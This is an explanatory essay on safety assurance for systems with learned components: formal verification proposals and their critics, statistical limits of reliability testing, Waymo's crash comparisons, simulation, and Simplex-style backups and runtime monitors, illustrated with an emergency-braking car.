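The example given for the claim about testing is ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before users got around its safeguards within a day of release. This is good evidence about systems that people are trying to break, but weaker evidence about a brake controller. The critics focus on the later premises.

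### Does the world model match the world?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world where accidents happen. Engineers verified the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proof did not cover the landing itself or the possibility of a defective transistor in the computer. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that the proposal shifts the difficulty to showing that the world model is accurate.

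*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to both, argues that a model can be vague as long as it excludes nothing that can happen. The verifier's enlarged sets use the same idea. The braking car's model, for example, could allow for any pedestrian movement at up to 3 metres per second instead of predicting what the pedestrian will do.

That would be sound, but it would make the car very slow. A pedestrian standing 1.5 metres from the car's path could be in it half a second later. With brakes that take 0.3 seconds to act, the car would be guaranteed to stop by then only if it was going no faster than 1.6 metres per second, about walking pace. Engineers could let it go faster by assuming that people on the pavement usually stay there, but then the proof would depend on how often people actually stay on the pavement.

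The dispute over DNA synthesis follows the same pattern. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would mean simulating a human body for years, when the leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The reply is that a synthesis machine could refuse any sequence whose proteins might let a virus into human cells, though it would also refuse some useful gene therapies. This answers the objection about computing power but covers only one route to harm. Dickson had also named another, inserting the sequence directly into a cell with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

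Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for a model that is sometimes wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A two-second conflict at 30 steps a second has 60 steps, so an ε of one in 1,000 gives a probability of at least 94 per cent. To guarantee the braking car's limit of 1 failure in 10,000 conflicts this way, ε would have to be below about one in 600,000, even if nothing else ever went wrong. The formula is a fair answer to the charge that the proposal ignores uncertainty, but it does not provide a value for ε. For a city street, somebody would have to estimate that value from observations.

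Uncertain sensors are harder to deal with than uncertain physics. If a distance reading may be off by a metre, the verifier can enlarge the set of possible states by a metre. This approach does not help when a camera network sometimes misses a pedestrian altogether, because any road that looks empty might have someone on it, and only a stationary car would be safe. Engineers therefore have to estimate the probability of a miss, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that estimate.

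Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because anyone can read Bak and Tran's assumptions and ask what happens if the intruder turns. Testing on public roads has a different advantage, which is that it includes things nobody thought to put in a model. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, accurate world models must be possible. This argument seems weaker, because a plan can succeed with a model that is right only most of the time, and that model may be encoded in parameters nobody can interpret.

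### Can anyone define harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague, and that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. A measurable substitute may track harm well only until a capable system starts optimising for it. Thomas Dietterich, the National Academies committee member, objects more broadly that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because a proof would require a perfect account of what one does not know.

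*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach by narrowing the task to specifying the states that a particular system must not enter, rather than everything people value. It recommends the approach for electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is good. It accepts that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots and less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. Emergency braking for pedestrians seems to be one of those problems.

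Narrowing does help with cars in one respect, because engineers can specify safety for a whole vehicle even when they cannot specify correct object detection, as Dalrymple and colleagues note. The rule "Never touch a person while moving" concerns positions and speeds, so engineers can write it down without defining a pedestrian in pixels. The difficulty remains in the world model, which must describe how a street with a person in it produces a camera image.

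### Can the verifier cope, and is it the same machine?

Hatfield-Dodds objects that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify. This would be decisive if the proposal required a proof about the parameters, but Dalrymple and colleagues also allow the verifier to check each output before it takes effect. With a simpler backup controller, the verifier may only need to prove that, for the next two steps or so, the system will stay where the backup can still rescue it. This is much easier to prove, and approximation errors have little time to grow.

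Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine they are using is the one the proof describes. The suggested remedy is cryptographic authentication with tamper-resistant hardware. A car maker that controls its own factory could probably manage this, but someone using a chatbot over the internet would have to take much more on trust.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test these ideas with its Safeguarded AI programme, under Dalrymple. The programme originally planned to show frontier AI doing useful work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the programme had dropped its plan to develop specialised AI for this purpose, because Dalrymple expected general models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.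 The programme put the £18 million into software tools instead, according to Ammann's revised thesis in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026).

Nora Ammann now directs the programme and Dalrymple advises it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a total budget of £59 million, including £22 million for eight projects on proving software and hardware secure. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the first-round projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. The programme ends in late 2027.

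ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity. Ammann still intends to move into physical systems as the tools mature, but for now most of the new evidence will come from software. A computer's behaviour is far easier to model than a street, so success with software would provide little evidence about the premise that critics doubt most.

### What cheap proofs change

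Until recently, finding proofs took so much labour that this alone was reason not to attempt most of this work. Ammann (2026) reports in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. AI is now taking over much of that labour. By 2024, she notes, DeepMind's AlphaProof had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in Lean.

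AI can also prove properties of software. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, on which general-purpose models produced verified code for 82, 44 or 27 per cent of tasks, depending on the proof language. In 2026, a team used general-purpose AI to translate the compression library zlib into Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

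Dickson expected AI to help with proving and much less with modelling and specification, which looks about right so far. The benchmark supplies the specifications, so its scores do not measure the ability to write them. The zlib property is short and clear, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. Somebody has to notice that and add a requirement about the compressed format.

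AI can draft specifications, and proofs that take little effort should make the drafts easier to check. An engineer could ask whether a car that never brakes would satisfy the braking requirements, and get a proof or a counterexample within minutes. Ammann wants tools that bring out such edge cases and hidden assumptions. But a person still has to decide whether each consequence is acceptable, as happened when Reluplex refuted a property on 35 ACAS Xu networks and the requirement turned out to be at fault. Ammann argues that as proving scales up, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and in her letter she calls getting these right for a real system "genuinely hard". She gives no figures to suggest that the effort this takes has fallen nearly as fast as the effort of proving.

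There is also less protection against a bad specification than against a bad proof. A small checker will reject a bad proof whoever wrote it, but if an AI writes a specification that leaves out wheelchair users, the checker will not detect the omission.

Checking proofs while the system runs does not remove this problem. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, proposes a hierarchy of components in which each change of state must satisfy the component's own rules and those of the level above before it takes effect. Gopinath proved in Lean that if every component and connection meets its local obligations, the whole hierarchy meets its overall specification. He would specify what the system must be able to do as well as what it may do, because a system that refused every task would break no prohibition. A proof covers only the properties in the specification, under the stated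 assumptions, and Gopinath writes that "selecting legitimate bounds remains a human and institutional responsibility". Engineers must also prove that the running system and its effects outside the computer match the model.

In the braking car, such a checker might let the car continue at 50 km/h for another tenth of a second because the road is clear for 20 metres and the car can stop in 16. The reasoning would be correct every time, but it would rely on the camera network to establish that the road is clear, which would be false whenever the network had missed someone.

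## How much reliability testing can show

Engineers can learn how often the camera network misses someone only by putting the car through conflicts and counting the failures. They need many of them because the car's accident target allows the automatic braking to fail in at most 1 of every 10,000 conflicts.

### The rule of three

Suppose the automatic braking fails in each conflict with probability p, regardless of what happened in the others. The chance that it gets through n conflicts without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. Testers usually rule out any p that would give a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest p they cannot rule out therefore satisfies

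(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the left side is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n. After n conflicts without a failure, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure probability is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For 3/n to equal 1 in 10,000, n must be 30,000. With one conflict every 1,000 hours, that takes 30 million hours of driving. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, would need 300 days. If the braking fails once during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the testers need about 47,000 conflicts.

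Many good cars would not pass this test. A car that fails in 1 conflict in 20,000 is twice as good as it needs to be, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 conflicts without a failure. For a car ten times as good as required, the chance is 74 per cent. A bad car can also pass by luck. A manufacturer that tests 20 designs, all slightly worse than the limit, can expect about one of them to pass. The 95 per cent is how often such cars fail the test, not the probability that a particular car is safe.

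Testing a system to show that it meets the common baseline for safety-critical systems, one failure in a billion hours, takes 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years with one system running day and night, or 342 years with a thousand systems.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (NASA, 1993) and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) argue that testing cannot establish such a figure. Both also examine ways to avoid the long test and find them inadequate.

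One way is to extrapolate with a reliability growth model. As programmers repair the faults that testing exposes, the gaps between failures lengthen, and the model uses this trend to project how low the failure rate will go. Butler and Finelli conclude that such models still need far too much testing. The faults left at the end rarely cause failures. A fault that causes a failure once in 100 million hours will probably not show up in a million hours of testing, so the model has no data about it.

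Another way to avoid the long test is to build the system several times. Suppose two teams write the braking software separately, and each version fails in 1 conflict in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both versions fail together in only 1 conflict in 100 million, and 30,000 conflicts would be enough to test each version. Butler and Finelli object that nobody has shown that the failures are independent. To check, the testers would have to look for joint failures by running the pair through 300 million conflicts, so they would still need the long test.

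Littlewood and Strigini also consider models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. They accept that engineers can support stronger claims by combining several kinds of evidence, but not claims anywhere near one in a billion.

Suppose the testers initially treat every failure rate as equally plausible, and the system then runs for t hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After ten years without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another ten, but only about a 1 in 11,000 chance of lasting another billion hours, or 114,000 years.

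Software may still be that reliable, but the argument concerns what anyone can know before the system enters service. It seems as sound today as in 1993, because better computers do not change the arithmetic behind it. The argument does not rule out testing less extreme claims. The braking car's limit of one failure in 10 million hours is 100 times less strict than the billion-hour baseline, and a large manufacturer has enough cars to test it.

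### What engineers knew before the test

The rule of three uses only the test results. But engineers do hazard analysis, track trials and simulation before they put a car on the road, and this earlier work should also count as evidence. Bayesian statistics can include it. Before the test, the engineers state how probable they think each failure rate is, and they then update those probabilities using the results.

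No engineer can defend a probability curve covering every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one statement, such as "we are 90 per cent confident that the braking fails in at most 1 conflict in 100,000". The calculation then uses the least favourable curve that fits the statement.

For the braking car, imagine 100 designs that all look as promising as this one. According to the engineers, 90 are good. The worst case is that those 90 fail in exactly 1 conflict in 100,000, while the other 10 are only just over the limit of 1 in 10,000, where a test is least likely to expose them. After 8,300 conflicts, about 83 of the good designs and 4.4 of the bad ones would still have clean records. A design with a clean record is therefore good with probability 83/(83 + 4.4), or 95 per cent. In general, the confidence after n conflicts without a failure is at least

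θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ],

where θ is the earlier confidence, ε is the rate it refers to and p is the limit. The number of conflicts needed depends heavily on θ:

| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Conflicts without failure for 95% confidence in 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,000 |
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 80% | 17,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 94% | 2,100 |

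*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) applies a version of this method to driverless cars. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) draws on such work and concludes that the method could make the amount of testing feasible for a developer who already has fairly high confidence.

But a developer has to justify that confidence. The formula would require no testing from a team that was already 95 per cent confident, so an optimistic team could convince itself that it didn't need to test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that machine learning rules out most of the established ways of gaining assurance, which makes operational testing more important. Yet this is where the method helps least. If engineers can't say why a pedestrian detector should be reliable, they are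 near the top of the table, where the worst-case assumption requires more conflicts than the rule of three. One of the researchers behind the method accepts much of this in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post that describes strong claims as still hard to prove and says the final confidence depends heavily on the confidence beforehand.

### Repeated trials are not independent trials

Both calculations assume that conflicts are independent. Real conflicts come in groups, because the same car passes the same school at the same hour every day. Suppose the 30,000 conflicts consist of 3,000 groups of ten, each so alike that the braking succeeds in all ten or fails in all ten. The testers then have 3,000 independent trials and can claim only 1 failure in 1,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method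 to such cases by adding a second unknown, the probability that a failure is followed by another. The same probability determined how often the braking car's network would miss a pedestrian in five pictures in a row.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much repetition matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They wrote 136 easy questions and three close variants of each. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of 18 models answered every version of every question six times. The researchers then calculated the chance that a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly on four tries each, or 16 times in total.

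On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time. Their average chance of getting all 16 answers in a family right was 85.8 per cent. Small differences in single-try accuracy became large ones on whole families. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 on whole families.

If the tries had been independent, a model with 97 per cent accuracy would have got all 16 right only 61 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁶). The models did better because their errors were concentrated on certain questions, which they tended to get wrong repeatedly. This clustering makes a perfect run more likely, but it also means that trying again often won't correct a wrong answer.

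Clustering also limits what a perfect score could show. The 544 questions come from only 136 families, so by the rule of three, a model that passed every family could still fail on about 2 per cent of new families of the same kind. A tester who treated all 3,264 answers (six per question) as independent trials would instead conclude that the model fails less than once in 1,000 tries.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the models' scores do not estimate how often they fail in ordinary use. A single person answered the original question from each family correctly 91 per cent of the time. The results also support Butler and Finelli's doubts about independent versions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, although three companies had built them. The models gave 78 failed answers on that variant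 and 11 on the other three questions combined.

### A forecast about driverless cars

Susan Paddock told GlobalSpec that in 2016 no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million driverless miles. That year, she and Kalra calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that showing such cars were safe would take hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. The fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

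The rule of three gives the lower end of that range. If human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet needs 300 million miles without one to show that it is no worse. The upper end comes from showing a small improvement. In 10 billion miles, human drivers would have about 100 fatal crashes, and chance alone could easily move that number up or down by as much as 20, so a fleet that is 20 per cent safer could only just be told apart from human drivers. By the same reasoning, a fleet that is 5 per cent safer would need 160 billion miles to show it.

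Ten years later, Waymo, the driverless taxi company that Alphabet owns, has driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo publishes its results up to June 2026, together with the data behind them:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
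| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The comparison follows a method from Waymo's own research, described in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. The Waymo crash data come from reports that US law requires, and include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human rates come from police reports and mileage records for passenger vehicles in the same counties. Both sets of data exclude freeways. Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have higher crash rates.

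About 180 of Waymo's crashes injured someone, whereas human drivers would have had about 1,020 such crashes over the same distance. The estimated human rate would have to be more than five times too high to cancel that difference. Waymo does adjust that rate upwards, assuming that 32 per cent of human injury crashes are missing from police records because people do not report them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The airbag figures have no such correction and show the same 82 per cent reduction, which is reassuring.

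A harder objection is that the human drivers include drunk and tired people in old cars. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are. The age of the cars seems to matter little. An insurance study that Waymo cites, covering 25 million miles, found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for all human-driven vehicles and 90 per cent fewer than for recent models. Comparing Waymo with sober drivers is harder, because nobody knows how far drunk drivers travel. Waymo also lacks the mileage data to adjust for the time of day.

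The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Axios's *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) explains that the researchers first had to discard about a quarter of the reported crashes, many of which were duplicates or happened off public roads. They could study only Waymo because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, as IIHS notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.

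The two comparisons disagree about particular cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that IIHS found a 35 per cent reduction in crash rate in that city, the smallest of the three cities where Waymo did better than people. In Austin, Waymo did worse. Waymo's own figures show 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 84 per cent fewer in Austin. The results should differ somewhat because IIHS used older data and counted crashes without injuries. But Waymo's injury rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while its estimate of the human rate ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. The percentage for a single city therefore depends largely on how well Waymo has estimated the human rate there. The overall conclusion that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets they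 use looks well supported.

The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test the rate of fatal crashes separately. Even if there had been no fatal crash in 271 million miles, the rule of three would put the upper limit at 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is roughly the human rate. Waymo has had only about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, against an expected 58. It would be surprising if its fatal crashes were nonetheless as frequent as those of human drivers, but this inference depends on serious crashes being about as likely to kill whether Waymo or a human is driving. The count of serious crashes may also be slightly low, because Waymo takes severity from police reports and cannot always get them in time.

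Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic has held up well. They were too pessimistic about injuries, partly because Waymo's fleet grew fast and partly because a reduction of 82 per cent takes far fewer miles to detect than one of 20 per cent. But they were right in their main warning, that developers could not drive enough miles to prove safety before releasing the cars to the public. Waymo collected most of its evidence while carrying passengers.

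### Updates, new roads and rare events

A bound from testing applies only to the system that was tested, in the conditions where it was driven. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires the evidence for a reliability claim to come from the version of the software that the claim covers. If the braking car's manufacturer updates the software every two months, its fleet will not complete the 300-day test on any version.

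Waymo's figures combine all its software releases. The company argues that separating the miles by release would leave too few for each, and that studies of other safety technology combine data in the same way. This approach is reasonable for measuring what the programme has achieved so far, but the combined figures don't show that the next release is safe. Waymo relies on a separate safety case for that. Zhao and colleagues tried to allow for software updates by fitting reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's road tests, using the occasions when a human driver took over. They recommend using the models to help plan tests.

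Evidence from earlier versions can still count after an update. If engineers have good reason to think that only 1 update in 100 makes the braking worse, most of their confidence carries over. But until they test the new version, their confidence in it cannot exceed 99 per cent, however many miles the old one drove. They would also need a record of past updates to support the figure of 1 in 100. That record is especially important for a neural network, because retraining can change any part of its behaviour.

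New places raise the same difficulty. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard" (Inquisitr, *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets*, 2026). The cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. A widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo, which had already had to halt freeway rides in California once that year, then stopped them everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

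The ban does not contradict the injury figures, because those figures exclude freeways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) similarly caution that the cars in the data drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Crash statistics also leave out a car that enters a construction zone but happens to hit nobody. The regulator acted on a hazard without waiting for enough injuries to measure it statistically. Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) mentions a recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles in June, followed by software changes, so the June figures cover cars that differ from the ones California banned.

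Very rare events can be absent from even a long record. An event that happens on average once in 500 million miles has a 58 per cent chance of not happening in 271 million. This matters more for a driverless fleet than for human drivers, because every car runs the same software. If that software handled dark junctions badly, the crash rate would not show it until a power cut turned off all the traffic lights in a city, when hundreds of cars could make the same mistake within an hour.

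### Simulation

Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing road tests with other methods, including simulators. A simulator can run thousands of conflicts at once and repeat them after every update. It can also run the dangerous ones more often, a method statisticians call importance sampling.

Suppose the braking car has trouble only with people in dark clothes who step out between parked vans at dusk. These conflicts make up 1 in 1,000, and the car fails in 5 per cent of them, so its overall failure rate is 1 in 20,000. Seeing 50 failures on the road would take about a million conflicts. In a simulator, engineers can make half of all conflicts be of this kind, so 2,000 runs will include 1,000 of them and produce about 50 failures. Because these conflicts are 500 times as common in the simulator as on the road, each failure counts as 1/500. The weighted total is 0.1 failures in 2,000 runs,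 which gives the correct rate of 1 in 20,000 from one five-hundredth as many conflicts.

The answer depends on knowing how common such conflicts are. If the true figure is 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 1,000, the car fails in 1 conflict in 4,000 and exceeds its limit. The engineers must also know in advance which conflicts are dangerous. If they have concentrated on dark coats, a failure that involves a carnival costume will rarely appear in their sample.

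A method called splitting needs less advance knowledge. Engineers run 1,000 random conflicts, keep the 100 in which the car came closest to the pedestrian, and use them as starting points for 1,000 new runs with small random changes. They repeat this until collisions become common. If they keep a tenth of the runs in each of three rounds, and a tenth of the runs in the fourth round end in a collision, the estimated collision rate is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, after 4,000 runs. Splitting works when danger builds gradually, as it does with speed and distance, but less well when a network detects a person perfectly in one coat and not at all in another, because no near misses exist to guide the search.

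Waymo reports that it reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the system avoids common human mistakes. But the sample consists of crashes that people had, so it contains none that only a machine would cause. The results also depend on how realistically the simulator reproduces the sensors and the other driver's reactions.

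More runs cannot correct an unrealistic simulator. Suppose rain on the lens would make the real network miss the pedestrian in 1 conflict in 1,000, but the simulated rain is too faint to do so. The car could then pass a billion simulated conflicts and still fail on the road ten times as often as its limit allows. To show directly that the simulator misses a failure in fewer than 1 conflict in 10,000, engineers would have to compare it with about 30,000 real conflicts, as many as the road test required.

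Testers can do better by checking each part of the simulator separately. A few hundred stops on a test track, on dry and wet asphalt, can show whether the simulated brakes behave like the real ones. The simulated image of a person in wet clothes under a street lamp is much harder to check, and most of the braking car's failures come from the network that interprets such images.

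## Monitors, backups and redundancy around a learned component

If the camera network misses a pedestrian in 1 conflict in 100 and the automatic braking is allowed to fail in only 1 in 10,000, something else in the car has to catch 99 of every 100 misses. Engineers try to achieve this by surrounding the learned component with simpler parts that they can check.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) recounts. It has three parts:

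- A complex controller performs well but comes with no guarantee. It can be a neural network.
- A backup controller is simple enough to verify and only has to keep the system safe.
- A decision module checks what the complex controller is about to do. It switches to the backup if the result could be unsafe, and switches back once the system is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes.

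The backup does not have to do the complex controller's job, a point that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to the design. For a car, a backup that can only brake to a standstill may be enough, even though it cannot complete a trip.

The decision module has to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover. Suppose a neural network controls the speed of a car travelling at 14 metres per second (50 km/h), and the module checks it ten times a second. The backup applies the brakes fully. They take hold after 0.3 seconds and then slow the car by at least 7 metres per second every second, so the car needs 0.3 × 14 + 14²/(2 × 7) = 18.2 metres to stop. But the network might speed the car up before the next check. If it can add 3 metres per second every second, then a tenth of a second later the car will have travelled 1.4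 metres and will need another 18.9 metres to stop. The module therefore has to switch as soon as an obstacle is less than 20.3 metres away.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that a safe switching rule depends on how well engineers know which states the backup can recover from. Those states change with the circumstances. On a wet road, where the car slows by only 5 metres per second each second, the backup needs 23.8 metres. A module that assumed dry asphalt would switch at 20.3 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle. Engineers can assume a wet road all the time, which causes many unnecessary switches, or have the car calculate the reachable states as it drives, if its computer is fast enough.

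Simplex protects against bad decisions by the complex controller, but the decision module still needs the distance to the obstacle. Radar can measure the distance to a parked van without any learned component. If only the camera network can detect a pedestrian, the module will let the car drive on whenever the network misses one.

### A safety kernel for a laboratory

*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a related design for self-driving laboratories, in which an AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. The AI's commands reach the equipment only through a safety kernel, software small enough to verify formally, much like the reference monitor in computer security. The kernel has each operation simulated and rejects it if the simulation leaves a set of safe states. In the main example, the AI proposes to inject all of a catalyst at once. The simulated temperature jumps to 300 °C, more than the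 reactor can handle, so the kernel rejects the command. The AI then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which the kernel accepts.

While the equipment is running, a control barrier function corrects commands that would take it too close to a limit. Suppose a reactor must stay below 100 °C, with a safety margin of h = 100 − T, where T is its temperature. The rule lets the margin shrink by at most γh per minute. If γ is 0.1, the temperature may rise by 4 degrees a minute at 60 °C, by 1 degree at 90 °C, and not at all at 100 °C. When the AI's command breaks the rule, the controller substitutes the closest command that obeys it. The controller would leave a request for 3 degrees a minute unchanged at 60 °C but cut it to 1 at 90 °C.

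*Safe-SDL* is mostly a design, so it offers little evidence of how often such a kernel would stop a dangerous command. It acknowledges that the verified parts are typically a small fraction of the code, and that sensor drivers and communications rely on ordinary testing. It also describes an automated synthesis that produced an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended product. The mass spectrometer could not distinguish the two, so the system continued and ended up with a mixture. Nobody came to harm, but even a perfectly verified kernel could have approved every step, because its information about the flask was wrong. The remedy was to add nuclear magnetic resonance, which works on a different principle from mass spectrometry.

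### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor watches a learned component in use and triggers a safe response when its output may be wrong. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, study a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. They distinguish three kinds of monitor, which in the braking car would be:

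| The monitor looks for | Example |
|---|---|
| Conditions outside the operational domain | Fog |
| Inputs unlike the training data, though inside the domain | A person in a carnival costume |
| Inputs that the network is likely to get wrong, familiar or not | A person in a dark coat against a dark wall |

Dario and colleagues stress that unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to error, because networks handle some unfamiliar inputs well and fail on some familiar ones. A monitor can instead look for errors by checking the outputs for objects that disappear or labels that change, as happened in Tempe.

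Detectors of unfamiliar inputs usually give each input a familiarity score and reject those below a threshold. The simplest score is the network's highest output probability. Other scores measure how far the network's internal numbers for a picture are from those for the training pictures.

These detectors still miss many unfamiliar images. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 photographs that the makers of ImageNet had mistakenly put in one of its 1,000 categories, although they belonged in none. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. The researchers tested combinations of eight image classifiers and 21 detection methods, setting each threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar pictures passed. The best combination also passed 64.4 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. The other approaches they tried, including models that link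 pictures to text, all passed at least 51 per cent.

This test is unusually hard because more than half of the pictures show a close relative of a known category, such as another breed. A car does not need to tell breeds apart. On NINCO, an earlier collection, the rate for one leading classifier was 3.8 times lower, but roughly one unfamiliar picture in six still got through.

The 95 per cent is also a problem because, at 30 pictures a second, a monitor that rejects 5 per cent of familiar pictures raises 1.5 false alarms every second. Engineers would have to demand several alarms in a row or lower the threshold, and either change lets more unfamiliar inputs through. *ICONIC-444* (2026) warns that the usual average score, which is the chance that a familiar picture scores higher than an unfamiliar one, can exceed 90 per cent without guaranteeing few errors at a strict threshold. In a task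 about almonds, the method with the lowest average error rate still passed 93.4 per cent of pictures of rye flakes.

### Calibrated uncertainty

A network can also output a confidence estimate, and the car can act on it. Suppose hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as braking unnecessarily. If the probability of a pedestrian is p, braking is better when 1,000 × p is greater than 1 − p, so the car should brake whenever p exceeds about 1 in 1,000.

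This works only if the network's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that, for example, predictions given a probability of 90 per cent turn out to be true 90 per cent of the time. The National Academies committee asks for calibrated uncertainty in Finding 3-5. It reports that calibration takes comparatively little data, but that the data must closely resemble what the component will receive in use.

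Calibration is an average, so it can hide the same problems as average accuracy. If a tenth of the boxes with a score of 0.9 were drawn at dusk and only 45 per cent of those are right, while 95 per cent of the others are, the network is still perfectly calibrated at that score. Calibration also doesn't cover objects the network misses, because without a box there is no score.

### Assumptions that nobody can check beforehand

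Most of these monitors are learned themselves. The National Academies committee points out that this can make novelty hard to detect, because a network learns to represent only what its training task requires. If outline alone was enough to tell people from everything else in the training pictures, the network may not represent texture. Someone crouching under a grey blanket could then produce the same internal numbers as a rubbish bag, and the monitor would not flag anything unusual.

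More varied training data helps, but nobody can know whether it varies in every way that will matter. Testing has the same problem. Engineers can keep some objects out of the training data and count how many the monitor catches, but this predicts its performance only if those objects are typical of the unfamiliar ones it will encounter later. Engineers who have pictures of an unfamiliar object will also usually want to train on them, and then the object can no longer be used to test how the monitor handles unfamiliar ones. In Finding 3-7, the committee concludes that learned components, particularly those that detect novelty or departures from the operational domain, rest on assumptions that "cannot be checked prior to deployment".

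The circularity seems less serious for the operational domain, because engineers can define much of it by what simple instruments measure, whereas no instrument measures whether an object is new to a network. Satellite positioning can show whether the car is on an approved street, and a light sensor can show whether it is dark, though fog is harder to detect. The committee suggests having independent teams specify and collect the test data for a monitor of the operational domain, which makes it less likely that everyone has overlooked the same conditions.

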